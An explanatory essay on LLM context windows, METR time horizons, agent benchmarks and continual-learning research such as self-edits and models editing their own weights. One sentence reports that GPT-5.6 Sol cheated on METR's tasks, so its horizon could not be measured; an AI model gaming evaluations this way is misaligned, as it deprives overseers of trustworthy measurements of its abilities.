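GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, and GPT-4 had 8,192 in early 2023, according to AI Central's *The Context Window*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a million in February 2024 and two million that May. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had just raised the record to 10 million tokens, but its accuracy on Epoch AI's two tests fell below 80% once the input was longer than about 460 tokens.

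The leading developers have settled on windows of about a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) notes that it took until March 2026 for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all to offer this, two years after Google first did. If windows had kept growing at their earlier rate from Gemini's two million tokens, the longest would now hold around 10 billion, enough for the three years of screen recordings.

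| Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 million |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 million |

The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and the Gemini figure comes from AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of chatbot add-ons. LLM Gateway, a company that sells access to many models, lists Grok's window as the largest. Customers don't always get the full window. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, several older models have windows of 500,000 tokens in Anthropic's own apps, and others have 200,000.

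### Whether memory is what stops them

Latent Space's *Context Drought* attributes the standstill to a worldwide shortage of memory chips. In March 2026 the newsletter predicted that context windows would not grow much beyond a million tokens within two years. The shortage has not eased since, and by August Latent Space reported that memory prices were rising.

Developers' decisions show that long contexts are expensive. Google tested a window of 10 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro but, according to Epoch AI, decided against releasing it because of the cost. Willison noted that in March 2026 OpenAI charged extra for GPT-5.4 requests above 272,000 tokens, and Google did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro requests above 200,000. Anthropic, however, had just dropped its own surcharge.

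DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stops at a million tokens of context, like its competitors, and a memory shortage doesn't explain that limit very well. A full window takes up less than a gigabyte, so ten million tokens would need only 9 gigabytes. If the arithmetic keeps growing at the same rate, each new token at that length would take about three and a half times as much arithmetic as it does with a short context. A server could easily provide both the memory and the computation.

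Training is a more likely obstacle. DeepSeek trained the model's sparse attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, then extended the window to a million. Very few texts are tens of millions of tokens long and require connecting the beginning with the end, so there is little data for training a model to do this. Experiments also take longer. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Epoch AI, says that researchers can test a model quickly when it answers at once, but much more slowly when it takes three hours. If each trial lasted weeks, they would learn very little in a year. More chips would let them run more trials at once but wouldn't make each trial shorter.

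Better model design has also done more than better hardware to fit long contexts in memory. DeepSeek's cache per token is now 1/437 of what it was in the company's first model, released in November 2023. Over roughly the same period, the memory that a closely linked group of chips can share grew about 32-fold, from 0.64 terabytes in a server with eight H100s to 20.7 terabytes in a GB300 rack. Much of that increase came from linking nine times as many chips.

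Hardware becomes the limit when many people want long contexts at the same time. With DeepSeek's cache, the 48,000 racks that Epoch AI counted could hold three years of text for about 20 million people, at 40,000 tokens a day each. With Llama's cache, they could hold the same amount of text per person for only about 35,000 people. Operators can move idle users' caches to disk, so hardware mainly limits how many people can be active at once.

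Each reuse of a long context also costs money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million for input the system has already stored. If the same prices applied to a context of 44 million tokens, reading it for the first time would cost about $350 and each later request almost $9. An agent that made 500 requests in a working day would cost about $4,400 that day, far more than most employees.

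## How performance changes as contexts and tasks grow longer

Several models now accept a million tokens, but they may not use all of the text they are given. Researchers test how much of a long text a model can use by hiding information in it and asking the model to find it. They also give models tasks that take people hours or days, to see how long the models can work without going wrong.

### Reading a long text

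The simplest reading test is called the needle in a haystack. A tester inserts an unrelated sentence into a long text, then asks the model about it. For example, the sentence might be a tip about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, placed among essays on start-ups. The question shares words with the inserted sentence, so attention can find the sentence in a single search.

Tracking something that changes is harder. Suppose a long log records that a parcel went into crate 7, that crate 7 went onto the blue lorry, and, hundreds of pages later, that the blue lorry drove to Leeds. To locate the parcel, a model has to find all three entries, using each one to look for the next. If the crate changes lorries on the way, the order of the entries matters too, and a model that misses one will name the wrong town.

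Early long-context models often failed even the simpler kind of test. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models 20 short documents, only one of which held the answer to a question, and varied its position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. It answered 56% correctly with no documents at all. In 2024 a team at NVIDIA released the RULER benchmark, which added tests of following chains of variables, like the parcel's journey, and tried it on 17 models that were supposed to handle at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of them found a single planted sentence, but only about half performed satisfactorily on the full set of tests at that length.

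In 2025, models could still accept much longer inputs than they could use reliably. Llama 4 Scout accepted 10 million tokens but became unreliable after a few hundred. *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models by Kelly Hong, then at the database company Chroma, found that models grew less reliable as the input lengthened, even when the task stayed just as simple. For example, they answered questions about a chat history better when given only the 300 or so relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000.

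Scores have since risen quickly on a test called MRCR. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, perhaps for a poem about tapirs, among many similar ones. It must then reproduce one particular answer, such as the sixth tapir poem, and the score measures how closely its text matches the original. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a million-token version with eight identical requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, scored 18.5%. OpenAI gives these results for its own models:

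| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

By September 2026, the best model's usable context for finding text was nearly as long as its advertised context. The MRCR benchmark requires some counting, but it doesn't test whether a model can combine facts from many places or notice contradictions between distant pages.

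### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. For each model they then fitted a curve that can be written as

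*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the model's 50% time horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish in a fraction of the time. It means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours.

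| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. Ziegler and colleagues had originally found a doubling every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

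Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly within this range, so it was easier than it looks. Difficulty does rise steadily beyond 30 minutes, so we can't discount the later growth, from 40 minutes to many hours, for the same reason.

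An employer would usually want a success rate above 50%, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values make *b* about 0.6. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%.

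Those last two figures mostly reflect how poorly the curve fits at its ends. It has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) warns that a model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, may be partly due to this effect.

### The end of the measuring stick

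To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and by 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so one extra success among those five changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration early that year was real. In June, METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks.

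Even within the range of task lengths tested, the evidence is limited. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of the lengths that determined scores in late 2025. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which developers deliberately train models to do.

METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) think AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The update also adds tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models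 graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

### Whether longer horizons take more computing

Longer tasks are a hardware problem if time horizons grow only because developers use more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit argument that this growth depends on compute. In its model, a system's horizon depends on its effective training compute, which is the FLOP used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Because new ideas get harder to find, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too. From 2019 to 2025, both horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate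 of horizons.

They checked one step of the argument on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Their estimate implies that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The team inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

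If spending follows OpenAI's own forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the projected delay is seven years.

The forecast assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and find that adding human researchers to the model changes little. A bigger problem is that horizons have not grown at a constant rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that is right, much of the acceleration came from a one-time shift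 of compute to a more productive kind of training. Hardware would then matter about as much as Whitfill and colleagues think, at least for systems that learn the way current ones do.

### Games without instructions

GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly with no extra training and at lower cost. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games on a grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed, so a player who finishes after many wasted actions gets little credit.

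In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model played with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long. The table gives the score and the cost of the run, to the nearest thousand dollars, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

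| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Without reasoning, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping a better record of earlier moves. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

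Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced the problem to the harness then in use, which deleted the model's reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had a record of its moves but not of the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company was testing its own product and changed two settings at once, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result.

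The size of the context window doesn't explain Sol's improvement. OpenAI's version had a limit of 175,000 tokens, which is about 175,000 characters for these games, since each character of a grid usually takes one token. Context was the bottleneck because it lacked the right material, and adding memory chips would not have fixed that.

Better context management explains only part of the improvement. With the reasoning kept, Sol still reached only 38.3%, while Astra came close to 100% on a different set of games. Under the standard conditions, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the newer model was also far better at working with limited memory. Astra wrote notes in a private shorthand, recording the position of each object and the moves it planned. Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. That would suggest that older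 models could do just as well with the right software, but the result has not been independently confirmed.

Models also depend on the context to write out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without written reasoning, Astra's 50% horizon is only about 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the horizons aren't directly comparable.

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned unfamiliar rules from experience while its weights stayed fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But each game is small, always responds in the same way to the same action, and has a definite end. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

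### Trials on real work

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences, most of which METR had already acknowledged. A program scores every task, so they leave little room for judgement. None involves working with anyone else, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to conserve a scarce resource. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that models do worse when people judge the work as a whole.

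One alternative is to test models on work that somebody needed done. In October 2025 a panel of judges assessed AI agents on freelance projects such as product design and data analysis. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, and results in some newer trials are much better. In OSWorld 2.0, models use ordinary computer programs to complete office tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But the scoring gives partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks.

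The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 did best on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office assignments, but fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong and Greg Burnham reported in October 2026 that the leading models did well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the open-ended parts. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks. None met its standard for an employee, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. Epoch's staff set the tasks and judged the results, so the trial reflects one employer's preferences.

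OpenAI has much more data, from tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents succeeded without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents were therefore still succeeding less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, eight months after METR gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes this as proof that METR's chart is misleading. He adds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

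The discrepancy may be smaller than he thinks, because people who know a codebase can get more done in an hour than newcomers can. METR timed skilled people who were new to the code. On a few issues from its own software, METR found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know their systems well. If the same ratio applied to them, they would finish 12 hours of a newcomer's work in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours, which is not far from what OpenAI's agents can manage.

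### Why long tasks fail

One explanation for these failures is that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so small gains in reliability could produce the growth in task length that METR has measured, without any new ability. Correcting mistakes also helps. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1%.

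If errors compounded at a fixed rate per hour, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. OpenAI's 46% success rate in October would fall to 21% for tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. In March, the predicted rate would have been 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. Toby Ord proposed a fixed error rate as a model of METR's results in 2025, and it fails in the same way for Opus 4.5. Based on Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a fixed error rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the actual figure is 27 minutes.

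Success falls more slowly with task length than compounding errors alone would predict, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Compounding errors must still cause some failures, especially in long chains of similar steps, but the number of steps can't be the main factor in whether agents can do a task.

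If the cause is instead poor use of context, the same model should do much better when its software manages context well. Results on ARC-AGI-3 confirm this for games, and OpenAI is now applying the idea to programming. Its coding tool, Codex, used to summarise long sessions repeatedly, and each summary could lose why an earlier fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes and let the model search its earlier context. But Astra can already find nearly anything in a million tokens, and its successor still failed Epoch's trial, so models must lack something besides the ability to find relevant text. On AA-Briefcase, the details that the best models overlooked were probably all in files they could have opened. The test doesn't show whether they failed to connect those details because of poor use of context or poor judgement.

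The remaining explanation is that models don't learn on the job. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests how much this could matter, since the contractors were skilled programmers who mostly lacked experience with that particular code. An AI agent starts every task as a newcomer, unless somebody has written down what it needs to know. The judges in Epoch's trial were staff who know from experience what good work in their field looks like, and much of that knowledge probably never appears in the instructions. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents are also weak at research judgement and planning experiments, which people mostly learn through practice.

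If people learn from their work and agents don't, people should also pull ahead in longer projects. METR tested something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, but agents with up to $10,000 each gained at most 1.5%. Agents were cheaper than people at small budgets, but the best agent stopped being good value at about $3,300. METR calls the human figure very uncertain. The agents also started from code that people had already improved 78 times, so the next gain may have cost more than the average one.

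These results could mean that agents don't learn as they work, or simply that they lack good ideas. An employer could test this by giving an agent and a skilled newcomer the same job for three months, with the same colleagues correcting their work, and comparing how both perform in the first and last weeks. If the agent started level with the newcomer and fell behind, the problem would be learning. If it was already behind in the first week, a better memory alone would probably not be enough for it to catch up.

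## Learning new knowledge and skills after training

AI agents may fall behind people on long jobs because they don't learn from the work. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need new methods to achieve it.

### Whether agents have to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in two essays in 2025 that they do. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use models for small podcast jobs, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The results were passable, but the models didn't improve with feedback as a human editor would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next pupil, a new beginner, and said nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions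 became.

Patel also pointed out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job. Otherwise, someone has to predict every skill a job needs and train the model in it beforehand, which is hopeless for the many small skills specific to one workplace. The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests, because common skills are worth teaching early even to a good learner, but his point about workplace-specific skills doesn't depend on it.

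Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied that a system can behave as if it were learning while its weights stay fixed. In the discussion of his Interconnects essay, he said he expected "more context and compute (and tools)" to be enough, since models already learn from what is in their context. He agreed that the learner Patel wants would be a better AI, but asked whether that matters if it is 20 years away.

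Epoch AI also see very long contexts as a possible way to achieve continual learning. A model that could reread months of its own work might avoid repeating its mistakes. Employers would first have to record far more of what happens at work in a form that models can read. Epoch AI acknowledge that when models ran a simulated vending-machine business, some went off course and lost large sums long before their context windows were full.

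Several of Lambert's readers thought that text would leave out too much. One compared a model with saved notes to an amnesiac who relies on a very long diary. Another pointed out that a doctoral student in biology knows more than she did at school ten years earlier and also approaches problems differently. Notes are a good way to retain facts but a poor way to retain skills such as playing the saxophone, so Lambert's approach should work best in jobs where newcomers mostly lack facts.

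### Notes and retrieval

Most memory systems for agents save text. After a task, the model writes a note about what it learned, and the software stores it. When a new task begins, the software converts the task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the notes with the most similar numbers, and adds those notes to the model's context.

*Magnolia* (2026), a paper on an agent for computational chemistry, reports a small test of what such notes contribute. Two models attempted four tasks from one project with the memory on and off. In a third condition, the researchers pasted the decisive facts into the prompt. Models that had failed without memory then passed the relevant checks, so they had lacked knowledge of the project's conventions, not the ability to reason about chemistry. This supports Lambert, but only for knowledge that somebody can write down. The researchers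 took the correct answers from the memory store, so the test couldn't include anything missing from it.

Models also do better with some kind of memory in larger tests. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of harness and memory, each with ten models, over 346 rounds of work. Every kind of memory did better than no memory. Adding a separate memory system to the harness's own helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 cases.

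Notes can hurt an agent's performance when it applies them to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a code-repairing agent on several families of tasks and found that a lesson from one family could mislead it on another. Retrieving only notes from the same family raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816, even though the notes themselves were unchanged. In a further 27 comparisons with the tasks in random order, separate memories beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The agent with the shared memory therefore did slightly worse on average than the one that never updated its memory.

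### Measuring what an agent learns

A high score late in a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent has learned, since a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts afresh each time. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

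If a system scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, and the maximum is 100, its gain is 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tests cover programming, radio signals, disease outbreaks, poker and sales forecasts. Specialists checked that each test involved something an agent could learn from experience and would not already know from training.

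| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $8 |
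| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This was true of most of the systems they tested, but Mem0 did as well as the full history when both used the same model. More expensive systems didn't reliably learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained over twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro at half the cost, and ACE cost the most but gained little.

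Agents often failed because they misjudged what to keep. They held on to early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong, or drew general rules from a few recent cases. They learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the disease test they learned almost nothing, apparently because chance correlations in the data misled them.

A gain of 25% doesn't mean the best system learned a quarter as well as a person. In the radio test, the score includes channels that hardly transmit until the last third of the run, so even an ideal learner couldn't reach the maximum. The models tested date from April 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games almost perfectly from the record of its own moves. Each test also has only tens of tasks, far fewer than an employee completes in a year.

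*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, from the same year, as a set of controlled sequences of coding, research and language-reasoning tasks that test both an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned in separate tasks. Agents will need that ability to learn a whole job and not just a list of facts about it.

### Why training on new material erases the old

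Instead of relying on notes, developers could keep training the model, which could in principle store the skills that text leaves out. But new training can damage what the model already knows. For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights are 1. For the inputs (1, 1), it correctly answers 2. A developer then trains it to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now answers the new question correctly, but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

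This is called catastrophic forgetting. In a language model, most weights contribute to many different answers, so a change that improves one answer can spoil others that nobody is checking. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes forgetting to limited capacity, which forces the model to overwrite old knowledge. But capacity can't be the whole explanation. The two-weight network has enough capacity to answer both questions correctly, with weights of 3 and −1, but training on the new question alone never finds those weights.

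Training on both questions together would. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new, which is called replay, but they need to have kept the old material and they pay to process it again. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss on new material + (λ/2) × Σ *Fᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²

Here *wᵢ*\* is the old value of each weight, *Fᵢ* measures how much the old answers depend on it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty makes important weights harder to change, which protects old knowledge but leaves less freedom to learn.

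A third option is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. For a table of 7,000 by 7,000 weights, the adapter might be two tables of 7,000 by 16, which together hold less than 0.5% as many numbers. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of corrections to the original weights. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while it is in place, it can still make the model fail at questions it used to answer correctly, and training the adapter on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier.

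*Nested Learning* (2025) describes another problem with resuming training. During the original training, the software stores running averages of recent weight changes and uses them to guide the next ones. If developers resume without these averages, they lose information about how the model learns, and later updates may work less well.

### Models that write their own lessons

Training a model directly on a new document teaches it little. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), using short passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. After training on the passages, a model answered 33.5% of the questions without access to the text. In a later test by Behrouz and colleagues, a model that had never been given the passages answered 31.9%. One likely reason for the small gain is that a passage usually states a fact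 once, in one form, while a question may require it in another.

Zweiger's team had the model write its own study material. Their system, SEAL, works in a loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", such as lists of facts that follow from it.
2. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and gives each copy questions about the passage, without the text.
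3. The software then trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that raised the score.

The score rose to 47.0%, and the model learned more from training on its own material than on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system, including one that changes the software around the model. SEAL allows only new training data and training settings.

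The method takes a lot of computation, because the software has to train and test a copy of the model to judge each self-edit. This stage also needs questions with known answers, which few workplaces could supply. Repeated editing risks catastrophic forgetting. In the tests by Behrouz and colleagues, SEAL scored 46.7% when it learned one passage at a time and 43.2% when it learned 200 together.

### Memory at several speeds

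Google researchers have tried to build models that learn at more than one speed. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe an ordinary transformer as having two kinds of memory. Attention takes in each new token immediately but keeps nothing after the context ends, while the feed-forward layers, which store most of what the model learned, do not change after training. They propose a chain of memory blocks between the two. One block might update its weights every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand, so that a passing detail affects only the fast blocks while a lasting pattern also reaches the slow ones. Their test model, Hope, outperformed a standard transformer on language tasks and beat several competing designs at finding information in long texts.

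The slow blocks can still forget when they update. Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method is meant to prevent this by moving knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones while the model takes in no new input. Before a fast block updates, the software adds a small new expert to the next slower block. It then trains only that expert, leaving the slow block's old weights unchanged, until the model with the updated fast block and the new expert behaves as the model did before. The software can then clear the temporary experts from the fast block.

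In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. While the model writes, the software adds randomly chosen experts to mix knowledge from different subjects. It then trains the model on the most useful texts by a process like SEAL's.

The most relevant test used two languages absent from the models' original training, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that learned both in its context, one after the other, lost most of the improvement it showed when it learned each alone. The version of Hope with the most sleep stages kept nearly all of that improvement. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages.

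On the SQuAD test, the full method scored 48.9%, a little above SEAL, but only 35.7% without dreaming. Most of the gain in factual knowledge therefore came from the practice texts, not the new memory design. The method's reported score on a set of only eight ARC puzzles was 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, a difference of less than one puzzle.

Google presented the sleep method in a blog post in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the post includes no figure for the computing a sleep cycle needs and no plans to use the method in products, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The models in the paper have at most 8 billion weights. The slowest block has no slower one to pass its experts to, so it presumably has to keep growing as long as the model keeps learning.

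In a separate paper also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues use sleep to free memory. Their model goes over its recent context several times, stores the content in quickly changing weights, and then clears the KV cache.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues reported that a model had improved itself without any training. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice math problems, and a programming session with all training functions blocked. The model could write code to change its weights and run itself up to 20 times per session to test the changes.

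In the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew from the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another gained 4.0 points. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains aren't cumulative. Three smaller models from the same family failed. One made no changes, and two broke themselves by adding random numbers.

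The model probably learned no new mathematics. It often reached the right result and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, once writing the same sentence 549 times. The best edit changed a single setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a similar result from MIT, where GPT-6 Astra edited a small model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra's edits stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly but couldn't improve another model that rarely repeated itself.

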